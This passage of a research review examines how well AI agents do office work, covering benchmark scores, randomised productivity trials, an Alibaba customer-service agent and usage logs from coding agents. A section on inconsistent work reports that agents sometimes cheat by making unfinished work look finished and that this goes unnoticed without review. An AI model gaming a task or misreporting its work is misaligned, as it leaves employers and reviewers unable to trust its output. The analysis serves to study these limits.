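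Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met its standard for employees.

### Furman's 20 economists

Furman told Irwin that if he were running the Council of Economic Advisers today and had to choose between current AI systems and 20 staff who had economics doctorates or were working towards one, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many of his former colleagues objected. He replied in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that 20 might even be too low, since about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it.

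He bases his argument on the mix of tasks in each job. As a junior CEA economist in the 1990s, he tracked data and wrote memos and drafts, and he believes AI under senior direction could do 95% of the job. The other 5% was helping the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips, such as finding him a new tie after a spill. The chair's job consists mostly of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and attending meetings, which AI can't do. He thinks that protection from AI depends on a person's tasks rather than seniority, and that most junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer than some senior economists at the CEA.

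Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collects the objections. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, says its analysis has to fit the president's agenda and even the day's travel plans, so the human skill of "reading-the-room" is essential. Furman's ten remaining people could do some of that. Casey Mulligan, a former CEA economist, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because better and faster research raised demand for it. This corresponds to a high elasticity of demand in the bookkeeping example, but it may not apply to the CEA's advice to the president, because he has time to read only a limited number of memos.

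Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the CEA, points out that his staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found a research centre at Yale. Her objection holds even if Furman is right about what AI can do, because junior economists gain experience while they write memos. Later employers get most of the benefit of that training, so an organisation might save money by cutting junior posts while leaving the profession short of senior people.

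Sahm also thinks Furman misunderstands what the council is for. In her reply, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战*, she says that the CEA's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models, unlike people, tend not to point these out. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo, as a CEA staff member in the 1960s, against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Staff on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve have less to lose by objecting than political appointees do. Newcomers who have not yet absorbed every doctrine are often the best at noticing that something is wrong.

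Neither side has tested its claim. Econvitals shows what AI can produce when a former CEA chair directs it and can recognise a bad answer, which is the arrangement Furman proposes. It doesn't show how often such a team would miss a mistake that a junior economist would have caught. METR's results on judgment and the misread experiment at Epoch AI give Sahm some support, though they come from other kinds of research.

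### Why the scores differ

| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Instructions and only the files it needs | An expert finds its work as good as a professional's or better | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Useful files mixed with irrelevant ones | The answer contains the facts on a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| RLI | A client's brief and files | A client would find its work as good as a freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
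| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks for which it has to gather context | Average share of requirements met | 65% (October 2026) |

Task length explains less of the difference in agents' success than one might expect. APEX-Agents has shorter tasks than GDPval, but agents score lower on it. Within the RLI, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't do some jobs that a person does quickly, such as transcribing music. A firm therefore can't use METR's time horizon to predict which of its office tasks agents will manage.

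The amount of context a test gives the agent matters more. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. GDPval goes further and gives the agent exactly the files it needs, although finding them is often a large part of the job in an office. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to decide which files are relevant. The type of output matters too, because most RLI projects require design software that agents use badly, while GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets.

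Scores also depend on whether a nearly finished task earns any credit. Hong and colleagues stress that at 65%, every task is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise the work. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 93% per requirement, it will meet all ten about half the time. Raising the average score by less than half therefore multiplies the number of finished tasks by about 36.

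In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. The researchers found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Employers could still see abrupt changes in what they can delegate, because they need finished work and an agent's work can improve for a long time before it meets that standard. This may help reconcile the view that automation arrives gradually with the view that it arrives suddenly.

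### Inconsistent work and cheating

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might succeed at each task half the time. In the first case, an employer can learn which tasks the agent does well and give it only those. In the second, someone needs to check its work every time, although running it again may fix a failure. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, showed a mixture of these patterns. On METR tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

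An agent with a low success rate can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. If a task takes a person two hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than one time in six, even if the person has to redo every failed task from scratch. At a 30% success rate, the person spends an average of 104 minutes per task instead of 120. At 74%, the average falls to 51 minutes.

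Cheating makes failures harder to spot, because the agent makes unfinished work look finished, as GPT-5.5 did with its bathroom picture. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a score, but most firms don't do this for everyday work. The table shows how even rare cheating adds up over a month. It gives the chance of at least one case at four hypothetical rates of cheating per task, assuming the agent does one task on each of 20 working days and the days are independent.

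| Share of tasks with cheating | Chance of at least one case in 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

If a cheaper model cheats more often, a firm that switches to it could lose its savings on tokens to the cost of extra checking, or might not notice that it needs to check more.

### From tasks to jobs

In Xu and colleagues' terms, these tests mostly measure work that ends at delivery. The agent hands in a file and somebody grades it. Many office responsibilities continue after delivery because a colleague has to approve the result, a client changes the request, or a later event makes the first answer wrong. A high score on a contract or a budget is little evidence that an agent would notice three weeks later that the document needs changing.

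The tests also leave out much of what happens before work is delivered. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, the agent receives one set of instructions and can't ask what the client meant. An employee would ask, and would also know the company's policies and which figures the boss distrusts. The scores could therefore be too high, but they could also be too low, since an agent in a real firm could ask questions and learn from corrections. Many of the scores are out of date, and better software around the same model could raise them.

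Even an agent with perfect scores on these tests could do only part of most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Brand and Burnham compare three tests and expect that if agents mastered all of them, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

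Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It removed the task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. But when Epoch AI asked the same model for a graphic in its house style and gave it many examples to follow, the result was cluttered, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart.

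## Controlled experiments on productivity

When an agent takes a test alone, the score leaves out the time a person would spend instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its work. Experiments can include that time by comparing people who work with AI and people who work without it. The comparison is misleading if people choose whether to use AI, because those who do may already be faster workers or have tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly select who gets AI or which tasks allow it, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Small groups can still differ by chance, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

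### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

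Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions, averaging 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged AI's effect on how long their work took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could have mistaken for less time, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the error.

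Becker and colleagues found support for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown: too much faith in AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings show that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, so the evidence for each cause is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

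### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
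| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates show time savings, but both intervals include zero. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently because it mistook the 18% speedup for another slowdown.

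METR considers the numbers very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

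A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no saving.

The first trial probably had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole may therefore have been better than the 19% slowdown the trial measured.

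*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of the missing gains in the tasks that developers submitted. AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the tasks that developers held back would have raised the average. Including them would have raised it by several percentage points, unless AI helped far more with those tasks. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%, but as the highest of 57 estimates, it is likely to be partly due to luck.

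METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model extra training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

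Because everyone has the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how either compares with no AI. It also covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure, and agents tend to do best on such tasks. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar compromise at the clothing retailer Gap, where all 388 employees in the experiment had Microsoft's Copilot and were randomly assigned to different ways of learning to use it.

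### How fast people think they are

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. In the late-2025 trial, the most favourable end of the interval for returning developers was a 38% reduction in time, which is equivalent to working only 1.6 times as fast.

Newer models and the tasks missing from the trial could account for part of that difference. The survey's sample could too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But respondents estimated that the value of their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, at a time when a different group, in METR's first trial, was working more slowly with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

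Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. METR could find public output from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

Speed and value can also differ when people estimate both accurately. If an agent takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher ten, it has made that job ten times as fast. But if the researcher would never have spent more than two hours on it, the dashboard is worth no more than two hours of ordinary work. When METR asked about value instead of speed, the median answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Employers who want to know what agents are worth should ask about value, though the answers will probably still be too high.

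### Chat assistants in office work

Most trials before 2025 tested chatbots or tools that complete a programmer's code, and most found gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists the main ones. Programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster in one trial, and developers in later field experiments produced 26% more. Customer-support staff with AI were 14% to 15% more productive on average, and novices were 34% more productive. Consultants using it did better on some tasks and worse on others. In the trial with the 56% result, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unrepresentative and that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data.

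*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their own professions, and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each person was randomly assigned one of the models or no AI. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and $30 for a good one. AI raised average earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, and about half the increase came from better work. Grades rose 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

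The gain was $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that Merali calls agentic, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The second figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The implied confidence interval runs from a loss of about $0.56 to a gain of about $1.24, so AI may have helped considerably or done harm. Although the tasks were agentic, the tool was a chatbot, which could tell participants how to make the timeline but could not open the spreadsheet or send the email. The experiment therefore did not test how an agent would do on these tasks.

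Earnings per minute also exaggerate time savings if they are an average of each person's rate, as these figures seem to be. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, so both earn $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 10 minutes and the other takes 50, their average rate rises 80% to $0.90 a minute, even though their total time is still 60 minutes.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in 2023 and 2024 that followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months in their normal jobs. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails, summarises emails and meetings, and helps write documents. The researchers used software logs to measure how workers spent their time, instead of asking them. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, organised the trial.

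Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. On average, they used it in 41% of weeks. For those who used it in at least half of weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time workers had been spending on email. They attribute the whole group's saving to these regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. The lower figure, about 3% of a 40-hour week, is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to buy Copilot for everyone.

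Copilot users may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though the evidence is only suggestive. They didn't write significantly more documents, and they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings. The typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot.

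### An agent that deals with customers

The Chinese company Alibaba has tested an agent that does part of the customer service work at Taobao, its online marketplace, where workers answer questions by text message. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 647 of these workers in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the agent as it handled standardised enquiries, and handled all other enquiries themselves. The remaining 345 handled all enquiries without the agent. Supervisors could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring algorithm prompted them to step in when it detected trouble.

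Average chat length fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in customer ratings or in how many customers came back with the same problem. In the 5.8% of chats eligible for the agent, length fell by 16.8% and ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the other chats, which people handled from start to finish, length fell by 1.8% and ratings rose by 0.09 points.

Chats in which the agent played no part are 16 times as common as those in which it did. If both kinds are about equally long, nearly two thirds of the time saved came from chats without the agent. Workers in the trial had an average of about three chats open at once, and those with the agent switched away less often from the chats they were handling themselves. A test of the agent alone would not have measured the time saved in these other chats.

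Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled without it.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of its chats | Chat length | Rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, weak evidence |
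| The algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm flagged an unhappy customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The agent finished only 3,874 chats alone, about 0.6% of the 680,676 in the trial, though that total includes chats from workers who didn't have the agent. Customers rated the chats it finished alone much lower than human chats but were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so they may have disliked how the agent wrote more than how it handled their problems.

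The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the overall results, because the chats that went wrong were not a random sample. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, but customers who became angry with the agent may still have had harder problems than customers in the matched chats. Part of the 41% could therefore reflect those harder problems rather than damage by the agent.

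When the algorithm brought workers in because a customer was unhappy, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought it was too late to save these chats. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on the chats that people had to handle themselves, while pay for agent-eligible chats depended only on their number. A firm that asks its staff to take over when an agent fails should probably pay them for the quality of that work.

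The fall in chat length doesn't show how much labour the agent saved. The average chat in the trial lasted 462 seconds, but the worker was active for only 248 of them. A four-minute chat run by the agent may take a few seconds of its supervisor's attention or all four minutes. There is also no longer-term comparison, because Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

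### Finishing code without understanding it

A supervisor who takes over from an agent has to understand what it has done. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add new features, all using the chatbot.

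Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. Their extended programs were not much better than the other group's, even though they started from better code. The lowest scores tended to come from students who pasted the instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically. This doesn't prove that those habits caused the poor understanding, since less interested students may have been more likely both to use the agent this way and to understand less.

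The chatbot was deliberately made much less helpful than a commercial one, so the trial is closer to comparing delegating code with writing it oneself. The trial also used GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards. A better agent would need fewer corrections, but there's no obvious reason its users would understand the code better. Most of the students preferred working with the agent despite admitting they understood less. In a firm, this weaker understanding may cause problems only later, when something breaks or a customer wants a change.

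### Differences between workers and between models

In most of these trials, AI helped people most where they knew least. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with it, and people with less education gained substantially more, but education still affected how well people worked without AI afterwards. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an earlier trial at Alibaba of an assistant that helped staff write replies found signs that it disrupted the work of the best performers. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

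Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this pattern for AI that only gives advice, but predicts that beginners will be worse off once agents with similar knowledge do routine work themselves. The student experiment only partly tests the second prediction. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code. Beginners using the agent produced code as accurate as the stronger students' code, though the stronger students still understood their own code better. An employer who looked only at the finished code would see no reason to pay the stronger students more. If the agent had done most of the work, the employer might also see little reason to hire the weaker ones.

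Estimates of how much newer models help differ widely. Merali found that each year of progress in models cut task time by 8%, which would take about eight years to halve it. In METR's pilot, switching to a model released about half a year later or less almost halved the time. The tasks explain much of the difference. Merali's participants had a chatbot and half an hour of work, much of it reading and writing. Their answers didn't improve with better models, even though the models' own answers did. The participants seem to have stopped once the work was good enough. In METR's pilot, a faster script was always better, so people had a reason to use everything the model could do.

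METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is not based on a randomised trial. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate measures progress in AI, which also depends on computing power and the number of researchers, so it doesn't mean that each employee is twice as productive.

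### Old tools, short tasks and unreliable timing

Trials are published long after the tools they test come out. Wang and colleagues published their results 21 months after the Alibaba trial, and the agent it tested dates from May 2024. The size of the effects in that trial and in METR's first one is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Other findings depend less on the model. People may keep misjudging how much time AI saves them, and workers will still respond to how they are paid.

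Short tasks are a more serious limitation. METR asked developers in its first trial to split up tasks longer than two hours, and the tasks in Merali's experiment took half an hour. It is hard to measure the value of an agent that can work alone for half a day on tasks this short. The savings may not be larger on longer tasks, because there is also more work to check. METR's eight-hour pilot is a step towards finding out whether they are.

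Short trials may also end before people have learned to use the tools. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied a company that programs industrial robots and found that results improved as the engineers gained practice and adapted the agent to their work. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. However, the case study covered only two working days and had no control group. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In the Copilot trial, the share of workers using the tool in a given week peaked at 55% when they first received it, then settled at about 37%.

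Measuring how long a task takes has become harder now that people do other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken 45 minutes by hand, using the agent took 33% longer from start to finish (60 minutes) but required 56% less of the developer's attention (20 minutes). Some developers in METR's second trial said that working this way made it hard to report their time. Attention is the better measure of labour cost, provided that switching between tasks doesn't slow the other work down.

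A long trial with a control group that has no AI would be difficult to run now. Dillon and colleagues could run one because Copilot was new in 2023 and each firm could buy only 300 licences, so most employees had to work without it anyway. Even then, some workers in the control group obtained licences.

### From time saved to output sold

None of these trials tracked a firm's sales. If 100 employees each save 1.3 hours a week on email, the firm gains 130 hours, about as much as three full-time employees work, but this is spread out as about 16 minutes per person per day. Managers would have to give people more work to raise output, or combine the remaining work into fewer jobs to cut costs. Some of the time may go to longer breaks or more careful work, which can benefit employees or customers without increasing sales.

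Time saved at one step can also be lost waiting for the next, as the models of bottleneck tasks predict. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose, but time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs rose several times faster.

Even when the whole process gets faster, revenue depends on demand, as in the bookkeeping example, and on how the firm charges. Suppose an accounting firm takes ten hours to prepare a client's annual accounts and charges $100 an hour. If agents cut the work to eight hours, including checking, and the firm finds no new clients, revenue per client falls from $1,000 to $800. If the firm instead charges a fixed fee of $1,000, revenue per client stays the same.

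Faster answers from an agent won't increase the number of problems Alibaba's customers have, so shorter chats let Alibaba either pay for fewer hours of work or give each customer more attention. During the trial, its workers gave more attention to the customers the agent couldn't help.

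## Usage records from coding and research agents

Companies that run agents log how people use them in ordinary work. These logs cover far more users and newer tools than the trials did, but they usually end when the agent delivers its result, so they rarely show whether anyone used it.

### How far to trust the sellers' records

Most of these logs belong to companies that sell agents, and outsiders can't check them. Four of the six people who wrote the main study of OpenAI's Codex work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors.

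The most reliable figures are counts of users, tokens and running time, which servers record automatically, but companies decide which counts to publish and how to present them. For example, OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through an organisation rose 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. That could be a rise from 100 people to 18,900 or from 10,000 to 1.9 million.

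Descriptions of the work are less reliable, because sellers have an AI model, often their own, read the transcripts and judge what the user wanted, how skilled the user was and whether the session succeeded. Estimates of time saved are even less reliable, because they depend on how long the person would have taken without the agent, which isn't in any log. Findings that make agents look less popular or less useful are more believable than most, because sellers have little commercial reason to publish them.

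### Who uses Codex

Johnston and colleagues compare people who have personal accounts, people who have accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but most users outside OpenAI still used only ChatGPT.

| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
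| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because the people who use Codex use it heavily. In organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. Codex produced 88.3% of the total tokens generated by engineers in organisations, but the average engineer's Codex share was only 26.8%. Among legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Agents could therefore produce most of a firm's AI output even if most of its employees have never used one.

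A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring job, such as a monthly report in the house style. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. Skills resemble the configured agents that companies such as ClickUp count, so this share is a rare measure of how many people use such tools rather than how many exist.

OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and a month later about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff could use as much as they liked. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption would look similar everywhere if it depended only on how good the model was, so the large differences must come from the workplace. That seems right, but the workplace includes its employees, and OpenAI's are unusually keen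 on AI. A firm with a monthly spending cap probably won't get the same results from training sessions alone.

### Requests for a day's work

To see whether people were giving Codex bigger jobs, Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read conversations and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do the same job without AI. The conversations came from a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, so the results don't cover organisations.

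The share of these users who made at least one request that the model estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates therefore distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but they account for less than half of the variation in solving times (0.65² = 0.42). Contest problems are also short and self-contained, so success on them doesn't show that the model can recognise eight hours of work in a vague request about a large program. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

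The result also depends on how often people use Codex, because it counts each person's longest request. If 1% of requests are for a day's work, someone who makes ten requests a month has a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Likewise, if the model wrongly put 1% of ordinary requests above eight hours, about a quarter of people who made 30 requests would appear to have delegated a day's work.

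These effects probably don't explain the whole increase. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, people would have had to make about 14 times as many requests to raise the share from 2.1% to 25.6%. Requests very likely did get longer, though by an uncertain amount. The estimates cover what people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

### How long the agents run

Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on 11 June 2026, the median user ran it for 2.5 hours, or an average of 0.3 agents at once over an eight-hour day. Employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running day and night.

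Peak concurrency gives a very different impression, since 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point in a week. But someone who starts five agents together and gets all the results ten minutes later meets that threshold with only 50 minutes of total running time. Peak concurrency shows that a person can direct several agents for a while, but total running time is a better measure of how much agent work a firm gets. Even at OpenAI, the typical employee's total came to less than one full-time agent.

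Most runs are also short. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic data on how long Claude Code works before it returns to its user. In October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes. By January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The 20 minutes of unattended work in the earlier fan-out example was therefore rare at the time.

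### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

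Fixing broken software fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched Computer, an agent for general office work. Research and analysis made up 25.8% of requests to it, and creating documents and similar files made up 18.6%.

Claude also rated how much each Claude Code user knew about the task, so an accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow counts as an expert. A session was a "verified success" if the transcript contained firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Profession made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone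 else.

Most of the remaining sessions did not fail. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of their sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in more than 90% of theirs. A memo has no tests to pass, so there is often no firm evidence that good work of that kind succeeded.

These success rates don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which AI helped beginners most, because experts would also succeed more often without an agent. If the agent raised novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 25% to 33%, novices would gain more but still succeed less often. The ratings of expertise may also be partly circular, because Claude based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which could reflect how well the session was going. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which accounts for some differences between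 users but doesn't solve this problem.

### Why a share of tokens is not a share of work

OpenRouter's records cover models from many companies, so they don't depend on what one company reports about its own product. The table shows selected months from the series that Borri and colleagues use to study job postings.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
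| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

Non-agentic use grew almost sixfold, from 19.6 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 112 trillion a year later, so agents did not simply replace other uses.

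An agent rereads its whole session at every step, so agents can use three quarters of the tokens without doing three quarters of the work. Suppose the agent that wrote the finance manager's memo started with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its 40 calls added 2,000. It would have read 1.96 million tokens in total. A thousand short chatbot questions, at 2,000 tokens each, use about the same. If the firm does both, the agent accounts for half the tokens. But if the memo saves four hours and each question saves one minute, the agent accounts for only 19% of the time saved.

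A less efficient agent that needed 80 calls to write the same memo would read 7.1 million tokens, and its share would rise to 78% with no change in the work done.

The definition causes smaller errors in both directions. It doesn't count an agent's final answer as agentic, because that response doesn't end in a tool call, but it does count a chatbot's weather lookup.

Counting requests instead of tokens avoids some of the distortion. In OpenRouter's sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, coding and agent tasks used 66.5% of the tokens. Their requests were five to six times as long as others on average, so they made up only about 26% of requests. The share of requests still doesn't measure the share of work, since one agent task can take dozens of requests.

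### The same request to a search engine and an agent

Yang and colleagues came close to an experiment by comparing 10,000 pairs of Perplexity sessions that began with almost exactly the same request. One session in each pair used Search, which answers questions, and the other used Computer, which can also run programs and create files. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. Computer's median was nine minutes, so a minority of long sessions raised its average. People also seemed happier with Computer. Their next message showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses, compared with 2.9% of Search's.

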